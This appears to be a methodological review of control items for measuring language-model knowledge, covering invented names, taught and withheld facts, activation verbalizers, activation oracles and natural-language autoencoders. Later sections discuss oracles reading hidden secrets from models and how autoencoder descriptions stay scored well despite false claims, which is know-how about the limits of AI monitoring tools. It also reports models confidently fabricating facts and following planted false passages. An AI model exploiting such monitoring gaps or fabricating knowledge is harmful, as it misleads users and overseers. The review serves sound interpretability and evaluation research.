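Lee and colleagues studied survey simulation, in which a researcher gives a language model a description of a person, called a persona, and uses the model's answers in place of a human respondent's. A persona who has never heard of a product should rate it without drawing on what the model knows about it. Ratings have no correct answer that could reveal whether the model used that knowledge, so Lee and colleagues matched each real product name with an invented one and compared the same persona's ratings of the two.

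The real items were obscure but verifiable terms from six areas: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. One person coded each term as favourable or unfavourable from reference pages, and the team left out terms with a mixed record. They generated 1,158 candidate twins using a non-word generator and a language model from outside the families under test. They compared the candidates with the real terms on letter sequences, token counts and surprisal (how improbable a string is), then discarded every candidate that any tested model identified as familiar. The final set had 178 real terms, 88 favourable and 90 unfavourable, each with one twin. The team dropped another 14 real terms because it had discarded all their candidate twins.

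The real and invented terms were imperfectly matched. Across the whole bank of items, token counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.602 using OpenAI's tokenizer and 0.646 using Google's, both missing the target of below 0.60. Letter sequences gave AUROCs between 0.471 and 0.620, depending on the area. Lee and colleagues did not recompute these figures for the 178 pairs they analysed.

One small experiment added a sentence to the prompt stating that the persona had never heard of a term, then asked whether the persona knew it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered 96 such questions about 24 real terms, and neither ever claimed to know a term. Anyone who judged by these answers would conclude that the instruction had worked.

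The ratings gave a different result. The main experiment collected 145,560 ratings on a seven-point scale from five models, accessed through their companies' APIs. With the same sentence in the prompt, favourable real terms scored 0.32 points above their twins on average (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The gap ranged from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 72 of the 88 terms scored higher than their twins. In two other conditions, Lee and colleagues left the sentence out, asked the persona before or after the rating whether it knew the term, and kept only the ratings from personas that said no. The gaps were 0.39 and 0.47. For comparison, a persona described as an expert and allowed to use its knowledge rated favourable terms at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones.

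For the unfavourable terms, the average gap was only 0.08, with an interval that includes zero. But this average combines areas where the gap went in opposite directions.

| Area | Favourable terms minus their twins | Unfavourable terms minus their twins |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.29 | −0.57 |
| Food additives | +0.51 | −0.15 |
| Skincare | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| Supplements | +0.33 | +0.18 |
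| Brands | +0.51 | +0.63 |
| Civic organisations | +0.05 | +0.24 |

Lee and colleagues divide each row into two components. If d₊ is the gap for favourable terms and d₋ the gap for unfavourable ones, then F = (d₊ + d₋)/2 is the part that favours real terms whatever their record, and S = (d₊ − d₋)/2 is the part that follows the record. For household chemicals, F is −0.14 and S is 0.43. For brands, F is 0.57 and S is −0.06, so a real company with a bad record still did better than an invented company name. This division assumes that being real adds the same amount to both groups and that good and bad facts have equally strong effects.

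They suggest that the difference comes from the question. "How safe is this for use around the home" is directly about the documented hazard, whereas a question about buying from a company is only indirectly related to its record. They formed these groups after seeing the pooled result, and the question changes with the area, so the explanation is only plausible.

### What an instruction to be ignorant does

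The study shows that an instruction can stop a model from claiming to know anything, while the ratings of real and invented things still differ. Telling a model that it doesn't know a fact therefore doesn't make a better control item than telling it to forget an event.

The study cannot show that stored knowledge caused the gap. A person who had heard of neither term might still prefer "Psyllium husk", which reads like a plant product, to "Psyllyer humb", which reads like a misprint. Lee and colleagues did not test such people, and they acknowledge that part of the gap may come from the form of the words.

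One of their results suggests that form has considerable influence. When they gave the models no persona, the twins of favourable terms scored 0.79 points higher than the twins of unfavourable terms, although none of the twins exists. This doesn't invalidate the gap of 0.32, because hints that a term and its twin share should cancel when one rating is subtracted from the other. But it means that a fairly small difference in strength between their hints could produce a gap of that size.

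The household chemicals are the best evidence that stored facts play some part. Hazardous real chemicals scored 0.57 points below their invented twins, whereas a preference for real-looking names alone would have put them above. But a real name can sound more dangerous than its invented twin, so even this result is not conclusive.

### Names screened by the models under test

A more serious problem with using the twins as control items is that the team screened them with the same models it used in the experiment. It discarded 697 of the 1,158 candidates (60%) because at least one model claimed to recognise them. In the rating experiment, the low-knowledge personas later claimed to know 14.3% of the favourable real terms, 4.9% of the unfavourable ones and 0.0% of the twins. The 0.0% doesn't estimate how often these models claim to know things that don't exist, because the team had already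 removed the invented names they claimed to recognise.

As a made-up example, suppose that a model claims to recognise 300 of 1,000 invented names 80% of the time, because they sound familiar, and the other 700 names 5% of the time. Its false-knowledge rate is 27.5%. If the researchers ask it once about every name and discard those it claims to recognise, about 60 of the familiar-sounding names and 665 of the others remain. The model's false-knowledge rate on the remaining names is about 11%. Using five models to discard names would usually lower the rate further.

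The 60% includes every name that at least one of the five models claimed to know, and some of the discarded names may have belonged to real things, so it isn't a false-knowledge rate either. If the models had erred independently and equally often, each would have claimed to know about 17% of the names (1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.6). They probably tend to wrongly claim to know the same names, which would make the average rate for a single model higher.

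The screening may also have widened the rating gap. If models give higher ratings to names that seem vaguely familiar, removing those names lowers the twins' average rating. The gap did not come only from the least plausible of the twins that Lee and colleagues kept. When they sorted those twins into four groups by plausibility, the gap ranged from 0.29 to 0.70 across the groups.

Screening by asking also distorts comparisons between elicitation methods. If researchers remove the names on which asking fails, asking will look more reliable than a probe or verbalizer tested on the remaining names.

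Lee and colleagues suggest held-out or cross-fitted screening as a remedy. In the held-out version, one group of models screens the names and a different group takes the test. In the cross-fitted version, each model takes the test on names that only the other models have screened. Either would reduce the bias, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, so some of it would remain.

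A stricter rule is to discard a name only on evidence that something real bears it, regardless of how the models react to it. When a model claims to know a name that passed screening, the researcher can search for what it describes. If the search confirms the description, the researcher should discard the name. If the model described a town that doesn't exist, the name should stay in the set and the answer should count as an error. Researchers who want to use the models' reactions to adjust the generator can do so on one batch of names, then run the test on a fresh batch without discarding any more names.

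### Names that turn out to belong to something

Even careful checks miss some invented names that are already in use. Dies and colleagues give the example "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers", but Alumil is also a Greek manufacturer of aluminium systems. Their web check for drugs searched for the name together with the word "medicine", which may not return a company. A model with knowledge of the company could reasonably call the sentence false, and the test would count that answer as false knowledge.

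Norminsk, another of their examples, becomes the Russian city Norilsk if you remove the "m" and change the second "n" to an "l". The rule against near matches should have excluded it, but that rule depends on which cities the search engine returns. A model might read Norminsk as a misspelling and answer about Norilsk. Researchers can avoid relying on the search engine by counting the letter changes that separate each invented name from every entry in the database.

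Invented names for people are harder to check than invented place names, because no public register lists everybody. A common first name with a common surname almost certainly belongs to someone, and even a generated surname may belong to a single family. A search can usually show that nobody prominent has the name. That is enough for most purposes, because a private person leaves little trace in a model's training data, but the researcher should also check that the invented biography doesn't fit a real person of that name.

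### Bixonimania and the cost of publishing

Bixonimania is the best-documented case of an invented term that chatbots repeated as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up this eye disease in March 2024 to test language models, according to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026). She chose the name so that any doctor would see through it, since no eye condition would be called a "mania". Two preprints (articles without peer review) blamed the disease on blue light from screens and named the USS Enterprise as a source of funding. Within weeks, Google's Gemini was presenting the disease as real and advising users to see an eye specialist. A study in the journal *Cureus* cited the disease and was later retracted.

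In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she relied on Common Crawl to carry her texts into the models' training data. The dates suggest a different route for the earliest answers. To Vima quotes Microsoft's Copilot describing the disease as real on 13 April 2024, but the first preprint appeared on 26 April, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. Osmanovic Thunström had also published two blog posts, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. A few weeks is very little time for a text to pass through a web archive into a newly trained model, so Copilot, which can search the web, most likely found the blog posts. If so, the answer came from a web search, and the model's weights may have contained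 nothing about the disease.

It is also unclear how much the chatbots' answers depended on the posts, because some models will describe a plausible-sounding disease when a user just names it. Asking about a second invented disease that nobody had posted about would show how often this happens.

Bixonimania no longer works as a control item because newspapers have explained the hoax, so a model trained on recent text can have learned that the disease is invented. Straight Arrow News reports that ChatGPT later said it was probably made up or a fringe disease, while Perplexity, an AI search service, described it as emerging. ChatGPT's suggestion that it was made up may well reflect knowledge of the hoax.

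Published test sets have the same problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad released their sentences on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and their paper also includes the names Staakess and Marbate. A model trained on these pages could learn to place Staakess in Marbate, or it could learn that both names are invented. The first would raise its measured false-knowledge rate and the second would lower it, but neither change would reflect how the model treats names it has never seen. The newest of the 12 models that Dies and colleagues tested came out in March 2025, months before Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad presented their work at a workshop that year. That model probably hadn't seen the names, but one trained in 2026 might have.

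The solution is to publish the generator, the lists of real names and the filters, but to draw new names for every test. This takes almost no effort, and the old names remain useful for comparison. If a model does much better on the published names than on new ones from the same generator, it has probably read the published list. Private names can also leak, because a company may train on the prompts researchers send to its service if its terms allow it. A set already run on a commercial model is therefore less safe to use on that company's next one.

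### Searching the training text

Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers have to rely on registries and web searches instead. On 12 August 2026, Lee and colleagues looked up their twins as exact phrases in Wikipedia, in Wikidata (its companion database of facts) and in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works. They call these finite checks and do not treat them as proof that a string never existed. Web searches are also limited to what is online today. The bixonimania preprints, for example, have been taken down, so a search might miss them now even if a crawler copied them in 2024.

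A few developers release their models' training text, including the Allen Institute for AI for OLMo and EleutherAI for Pythia. With an index of that text, a researcher can count every occurrence of a phrase. The researcher searches for each invented name by itself, reads the passages that turn up, and then searches for both names from a sentence together. Searching for letters is safer than searching for tokens, because a model may split the same word differently at the start of a line and after a space. The search should also cover plurals, missing accents, other capitalisation, other alphabets, and words split by a line break.

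A hit doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the name, since one mention may leave no usable trace in the weights. The passage may also be about something else with the same name, as with Alumil. Dropping such a name is still simplest, because it is easy to replace.

If the search finds nothing, the indexed text does not contain the string in the spellings tried. That text may differ from what the model was trained on. An index of the pretraining data leaves out the example conversations used in post-training, and the developer may have filtered the data again after releasing it. The search also doesn't cover text that a tool or the prompt supplies during the test.

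Within those limits, an empty search result is strong evidence of absence when the search is for an invented name, because text about Staakess would nearly always have to use that name. It is much weaker evidence when the search is for a fact about real people or places, because a document can state the fact in words that nobody thought to search for.

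## Facts taught to one model and withheld from another

Researchers who train the model themselves can invent facts, teach some of them to one copy of the model, and keep the others out of its training, so they do not depend on searching its training text. The taught facts serve as positive controls and the withheld facts as control items.

### Dividing the facts at random

Suppose researchers invent 200 people and give each a home country, a favourite food and so on. They randomly assign 100 people to a taught set and 100 to a withheld set. They train one copy of the model on many texts about the taught people and leave a second copy unchanged. They ask both copies about the taught people to confirm that the trained copy learned the facts and the unchanged copy cannot produce them. Then they run the elicitation method on both copies.

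Treating later events and invented names as unknown relies on claims about training text that researchers usually cannot inspect. When researchers teach the facts themselves, they know exactly what they added, and testing the untrained copy would reveal any facts the model had already learned. Choosing at random which facts to teach and which to withhold also makes the two sets alike, on average, in spelling, subject and how easily someone could guess the answers. A method that reacts to strange names gains no advantage, because the taught names are equally strange. If a few names belong to real people, they are as likely to be in one set as in the other, so their effect mostly cancels when the researchers subtract one set's score from the other's.

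In a made-up example, a method reports a home country for 70 of the 100 taught people and 25 of the 100 withheld ones. Its false-knowledge rate is 25%, and the 45-point gap comes from the training. The standard error of that gap is √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100), or about 6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Training another copy of the model on the 100 withheld people instead would let each person serve once as taught and once as withheld.

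The withheld set is needed even when there is an untrained copy of the model to compare against. A model that has been trained on thousands of short biographies may make one up for any unfamiliar name, and only asking it about the withheld people measures how often it does so. The random draw should also assign whole people rather than single facts, because a model that has learned that someone comes from Pakistan can guess at their favourite food.

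### How a verbalizer gets its answer

This design is particularly useful for verbalizers, because a verbalizer is itself a language model with facts in its weights. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of building one. Both insert activations from the model under study, the target model, into the verbalizer's computation.

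Patchscopes needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target. The researcher gives the target a text such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", copies the activation of the last token at one layer, and pastes it over the placeholder x in a second prompt, "The country of origin for x", which the verbalizer then continues. Li and colleagues pasted each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, this gives 32 answers per question, and they counted a question as correct if any of them contained the right answer.

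Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) copies the activations of all the tokens in the text and pastes them into the verbalizer's first layer. It requires training on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations. LIT gives one answer per question.

Researchers usually test these methods on facts about things named in the text, such as the currency of the United States. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama the same questions and the text, but no activations. It averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. They also trained a model that reconstructed the text nearly word for word from the activations of all its tokens. A verbalizer can therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, which researchers call text inversion.

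One alternative is to use a verbalizer from a different model family, with different facts in its weights. But when Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from Mistral, to describe Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on tasks where Llama's own verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84. They instead used facts they had taught only to the target model.

### Three versions of PersonaQA

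The team built a data set, PersonaQA, of 72 invented people with six attributes each: country of origin and favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all. The team trained a copy of Llama and a copy of Ministral on these texts. They did not train the verbalizers on them.

In the original version, the attributes fit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version keeps the names but swaps their attributes, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is invented, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives Llama's accuracy on the first two versions. The columns marked "no activations" give the accuracy of an ordinary model that received only the name and the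 question.

| Attribute | Original, no activations | Original, Patchscopes | Original, LIT | Shuffled, no activations | Shuffled, Patchscopes | Shuffled, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
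| Sport | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

On the fantasy version, both methods scored 0.00 on all six attributes. The pattern was the same for Ministral, where LIT's country accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.01 to 0.00.

LIT scored 0.72, against 0.36 for a model without activations, but a further check showed that the target's knowledge does not explain the difference. Li and colleagues took the target that had learned the shuffled facts and scored LIT's answers against the original ones. That target had never read that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, yet LIT's country accuracy was 0.94, higher than on the target that had learned the original facts. Against the shuffled facts, which this target did learn, LIT's country accuracy was 0.03. LIT evidently took the name from the activations and supplied the country that usually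 goes with such a name.

After the shuffle, Patchscopes still scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. To find out how much of this was luck, the team asked an ordinary Llama the same question 32 times, as many attempts as Patchscopes had, with a different random seed each time, and again accepted any correct answer. Without being given any activations, it scored 0.19 on both attributes and 0.00 on food and drink. There are few popular sports, so 32 attempts will often include the right one. Patchscopes' remaining lead of a few points may come from the ordinary model's wordier answers, because only the first 20 tokens counted.

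### When only the target knows, and when only the verbalizer knows

The zeros on the fantasy version are misses, because the target knew these facts and a verbalizer should have reported them. When Li and colleagues checked, the target completed sentences such as "x is from" correctly for between 50% and 92% of the people, depending on the attribute, while an untrained Llama scored 0.00 on every attribute. The zeros also don't give a false-knowledge rate, because the scoring records only whether an answer was correct, so a verbalizer that always placed Gravos Brixuna in Japan would score zero too.

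The verbalizer may not have caused the miss. It had never seen the word "Zephyrball" and could hardly have produced it, but the target may also not have recalled the sport while processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether a verbalizer can put it into words.

A test for invented knowledge requires a verbalizer trained on facts that the target has not seen. Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, and trained the verbalizer on 160 of them. The target was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on any of the 200. Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50, and LIT between 0.12 and 0.45. A method that faithfully described the activations would have scored 0, so Li and colleagues conclude that the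 verbalizer presented its own knowledge as the target's.

A score of zero is expected only from a verbalizer that reports finding nothing, and these verbalizers always answer. One that has learned the ten possible countries and names one at random will be right 10% of the time, and more often if there are fewer than ten values or some are common. LIT's lowest score, 0.12 for countries, is about what guessing would produce. The verbalizer had hardly learned the countries, since it could complete only 14% of them correctly before its LIT training.

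For Patchscopes, the guess rate is much higher. With *k* equally common values and *n* independent attempts, the probability of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ

With ten possible values and 32 independent guesses, the chance of at least one correct guess is about 0.97. The scores of 0.24 to 0.50 are far lower, presumably because many of the 32 continuations repeat each other or name no value. But three to seven independent guesses would be enough to produce these scores, so they are not evidence that the verbalizer retrieved what it had learned about a particular person. LIT's 0.45 for favourite foods is harder to explain by guessing, unless one food was very common among the people tested.

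The target knew nothing about these people, so any definite answer from a verbalizer was invented, even if it was a guess that happened to match. Counting only the matches understates the error, and the actual false-knowledge rate may be close to 1.

The scores are most informative when compared with those from another of the team's experiments. In that experiment, the target had learned about all 200 people, and the same verbalizer answered questions about the 40 people left out of the verbalizer's training.

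| Attribute | Patchscopes, target taught | Patchscopes, target untaught | LIT, target taught | LIT, target untaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

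Teaching the target made no visible difference, and the averages are slightly higher without it. Li and colleagues take the results for the taught target as a sign that verbalizers work when they share the target's knowledge, but the results for the untaught target suggest that most of these scores do not come from the target. The comparison is rough. According to the paper, the verbalizer had learned the names given to the untaught target, so the two groups of people may differ. If the team reused the 40 left-out people instead, neither model knew the answers and the whole score was guesswork. Patchscopes scores also vary from run to run. On the earlier test about real things, the average was 0.38 when the jobs ran in parallel on separate processors and 0.49 when they ran one after another, so differences of two or three points are not meaningful.

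In one experiment, some information did pass from the target to a verbalizer that lacked it. The target read a list of one person's attributes in the shuffled version, ending in "Their name is". The verbalizer, trained on the original version, had to supply the name. It never gave the full name, but at the last layers it got part of the name right in 14% of cases, compared with none when the target had also learned only the original version. Li and colleagues point out that the two models share most of their weights and that they pasted each activation into the layer it came from. The verbalizer may only have finished a computation that the target had nearly completed.

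### Activation oracles

The next generation of verbalizers gets much more varied training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four models on about a million examples to answer questions about the original model's activations. Their oracles add the pasted activation to what is already there instead of replacing it. If h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v the one from the target, the new value is

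h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This gives the added part the same length as h, whichever layer v came from.

The oracle's training examples ask about a hidden instruction that the target received, ask the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations, or ask yes/no questions about a text, including whether a statement such as "The city of Paris is in Italy" is true. The correct answer to a true-or-false question comes from a data set and doesn't depend on what the target knows, so an oracle can learn to recover the sentence from the activations and check it against its own knowledge.

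Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people and taught it to three open models. They trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, then applied them to the copies that had learned the facts. On open-ended questions, accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training. Accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, but for that model the differences between kinds of oracle training were within error.

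A single attribute value often belongs to only three to five of the 100 people, so always naming the same one would score about 3% to 5%. The untrained verbalizer's score is near that guess rate, and 14% is probably above it. This is uncertain because a few sports and music genres may be common, and training could teach the oracle to give short, popular answers that match more often. On the other hand, the shuffle left nobody with their original value, so an oracle that guesses from the name will do worse than one that guesses blindly. Running the same trained oracle on an untaught copy of the model would settle the question with almost no extra work, since the researchers started from that copy.

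Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty and so often answer even when their confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports the same problem in the released Qwen3 oracles. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and they hallucinated confidently when the researchers pushed for specifics.

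### Can a verbalizer report that nothing is there?

An oracle could in principle learn to answer "unknown", but its training questions may reward guessing instead. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that many answers in LatentQA are hard to recover from the activations, so an oracle can lower its error by inventing plausible ones. They replaced LatentQA with questions about the model's own reasoning. Another language model splits a chain of reasoning in two and asks questions about the second part whose answers are not in the text of the first part but could plausibly be recovered from its activations. This was their most effective change, but they report that oracles still hallucinate frequently.

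An oracle's "No" doesn't necessarily mean that the target model lacks the knowledge. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On one yes/no task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated positive from negative cases with an AUROC of 0.83. If researchers asked such an oracle whether the target knows the capital of an invented country, its "No" would be evidence of ignorance only if it also answered "Yes" for the positive controls.

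Asking the oracle for its confidence doesn't help much either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence barely indicates whether its answer is correct, and that the same is true of oracles.

Agreement between repeated answers is more promising. Bauer and colleagues used target models that had each learned a secret word, and they asked the oracle ten times what the word was. The oracle's unfiltered accuracy was 46.6%. Keeping an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the items. The filter also discarded about three fifths of the correct answers. It in effect lets the oracle abstain, which is the correct response to a control item.

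But every one of those targets had a secret. When there is nothing to find, a verbalizer with a default answer will repeat it ten times out of ten, as LIT probably did with Pakistan. Before trusting the filter, I would want to know its false-knowledge rate, meaning the share of answers that pass it when the oracle is applied to the original model, which has no secret word.

Natural-language autoencoders don't use written questions and answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together at Anthropic. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training minimises the squared distance between the original and reconstructed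 activations. Anthropic says it uses this approach because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. The team therefore counts a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

This objective has no obvious way to reward admitting ignorance. A description of an unknown person's activation has to distinguish it from other activations, and a false detail may do so as well as a true one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much false claims affect the score. Across 40 conversations, the true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent versions that falsified one, two or four of its claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The score therefore identifies the right activation reliably but barely changes when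 a claim about it is wrong.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to use several layers and positions and reduced the number of false claims. They also found that scores on all their auditing tests improved early in training but that long training could make some of them worse, so a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more truthful description. These results concern activations that contain something to describe. The corresponding control is to have an autoencoder describe the model's activations for a person whose facts were withheld from it, and to count the biographical claims in the description.

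### Fictitious authors, fictional events and filtered data

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove facts from trained models, has used taught and withheld facts for some time. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers teach a model all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they train a reference model on only the remaining authors, so the questions about the withheld authors can serve as control items. The benchmark has been public for more than two years, and a recent base model's training data may include it, so researchers should first check that the model fails the questions before fine-tuning.

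Question sets about invented people resemble one another, and a model can learn the pattern of the questions without learning much else. In 2025, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released a fictional question set that is closer to ordinary training data. It has documents about made-up events, written to look like web text, and separate questions about those events. The taught copy can be trained on the documents without ever seeing the questions.

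Researchers can also withhold real facts by filtering a model's pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered data. The unfiltered model learned these facts in the ordinary way, so this design avoids the artificiality of invented biographies. But the filters removed text by subject rather than at random, and a method may behave differently on biology than on history for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Some answers also follow from general science that the filters left in. It is best to compare a method's results on the withheld facts with its results on the same facts in the unfiltered model.

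### Facts learned in a hurry

The main drawback of the taught-and-withheld design is that models may not store facts learned in a short burst of extra training the way they store ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that their taught models were right more than 80% of the time on open questions like those in the training texts ("What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?"). On yes/no versions ("Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?"), they were right about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although a person who knew her sport would answer both. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the taught models they were reading.

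If a model can produce a fact only as the continuation of a familiar kind of text, the fact may not appear in the activations of the name alone, and an elicitation method may miss it without being flawed. Allen-Zhu and Li, whose synthetic biographies from 2024 are a forerunner of PersonaQA, found that a model could memorise biographies word for word and still fail to answer questions about the people, unless it was trained on several wordings of each biography. With varied wordings, the attributes could be read from the activations of the name. Li and colleagues did write 500 texts for each person, and a simple probe trained on Llama's activations for 160 of the larger set's people then got between 18% and 38% right on the other 40. This suggests that the activations held some of the information, but with at most ten values per attribute and 40 test people, it is a weak positive control.

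The extra training can also make facts too easy to find. Training on a narrow set of texts can leave traces in the activations even when the prompt is about something else. A verbalizer that picks up such a trace might report the subject of the training without reading any particular fact. To weaken these traces, Karvonen and colleagues used training data that was 90% general chat for their models with secrets. Splitting people at random into taught and withheld groups is a further safeguard, since a trace of the training as a whole would affect both groups equally.

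The design also requires a lot of computing and access to a model's weights, or at least to a service for training it further. Li and colleagues estimate that their study took at least 3,000 GPU hours, including 96 for each of the main taught models, which all have about 8 billion parameters. A model would probably store invented facts more naturally if the documents containing them were mixed into its original training data rather than added afterwards, but few researchers outside the developers of large models can afford to train a capable model from scratch.

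## Answers guessed from the wording, the name or the context

A model can correctly answer a question about a fact that was kept out of its training. The question may contain the answer, the person's name may hint at it, or one answer may be right for most of the people in the test. The guess rate is how often the model gives the right answer without knowing the fact. Researchers who don't measure it can mistake a correct guess for contamination, or credit an elicitation method with finding knowledge that the model doesn't have.

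### Questions that give the answer away

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models 1,802 questions about news events between November 2024 and April 2026, all after the models' stated cutoffs. Besides the question, the prompt contained only an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge or reply with a fixed phrase if it didn't know. The models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of the questions correctly.

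OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered three questions that a model whose training data ended in June 2024 could answer without having seen any later news. The first was how long Boko Haram's insurgency in the Nigerian state of Borno had lasted by April 2026. The insurgency began in 2009, so subtraction gives 17 years. The second was when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, a date the company had announced years in advance. The third was which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. That question came from an April 2026 news event, but the answer had been public since his election.

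Other questions narrow down the answer without giving it away. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) includes one that asks who won the 2025 Academy Award for Best Supporting Actor for *A Real Pain*. The film has two leading men, so a model that knows the cast has about an even chance of guessing the winner.

A question-only baseline exposes both kinds. If the test asks for a label, such as true or false, researchers can train a simple classifier on the questions' wording alone. For open questions, they can ask a model whose training data ended well before the event. If that model is also right, the question can be answered without knowledge of the event.

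### Answers taken from the prompt

Lai and Huang also gave the models each question with a short passage that supported the right answer, and asked five of them about events from 2020 to April 2024. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Earlier events, question only | Later events, question only | Later events, with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Jul 2024 | 41.0% | 1.3% | 82.7% |
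| Llama 4 Maverick | Aug 2024 | 52.5% | 1.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Jun 2024 | 59.8% | 4.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Sep 2024 | 77.9% | 4.6% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | Jun 2024 | 62.4% | 10.0% | 86.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | not tested | 1.8% | 71.6% |

Removing everything from the prompt except the question shows that nearly all the answers in the last column came from the passage. A researcher who saw only that column might think that the models knew these events well. GPT-5.1 also followed false passages, giving the planted wrong answer to 92.0% of the later questions, although the prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and allowed the model to rely on its own knowledge.

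A passage that doesn't contain the answer can still lead a model to make one up. When the passages for the later events left the answer out, GPT-4.1 Mini declined only 27.0% of the questions. Since it knew so few of the answers, it must have made up most of those it gave.

The question-only column gives a measured floor for these control items. Any method that reads these models should make them appear to know a few percent of later events, or about a tenth for o4-mini. The floor is probably too low for methods that always give an answer, because the prompt allowed the models to abstain. Contamination may also have raised it, since Anthropic says Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data runs through November 2024, the first month of the set. A model graded the answers with no human check, though a second model agreed with it on 92.0% of a sample of 200.

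GPT-4.1 Mini and o4-mini have the same stated cutoff, but o4-mini was right about twice as often. This may be because it reasons before it answers, which would help with questions like the one about Boko Haram, or because it abstained less often. A guess rate measured on one model therefore doesn't apply to another, even one with the same cutoff.

### One answer that fits most people

*Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026), a single-author report on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, describes a method that seemed to extract facts from the model with perfect accuracy. To find a person's native language, the method takes the model's activation for the name, applies a transformation fitted on 2,000 people whose native languages are recorded, and picks the closest match among 16,648 candidates. A gate accepts the match only if a database of 66.4 million linked facts connects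 the person to that language by at least two independent routes. The author hid all the native-language links in the database so that the gate couldn't look up the answer.

The gate accepted 55 of the native languages the model proposed, and all were right. The author then replaced the model's proposals with "French" for everybody. The gate accepted 63 of these answers, and 56 (88.9%) were right. With "United States" as everybody's citizenship, it accepted 86 answers, and 57 (66.3%) were right.

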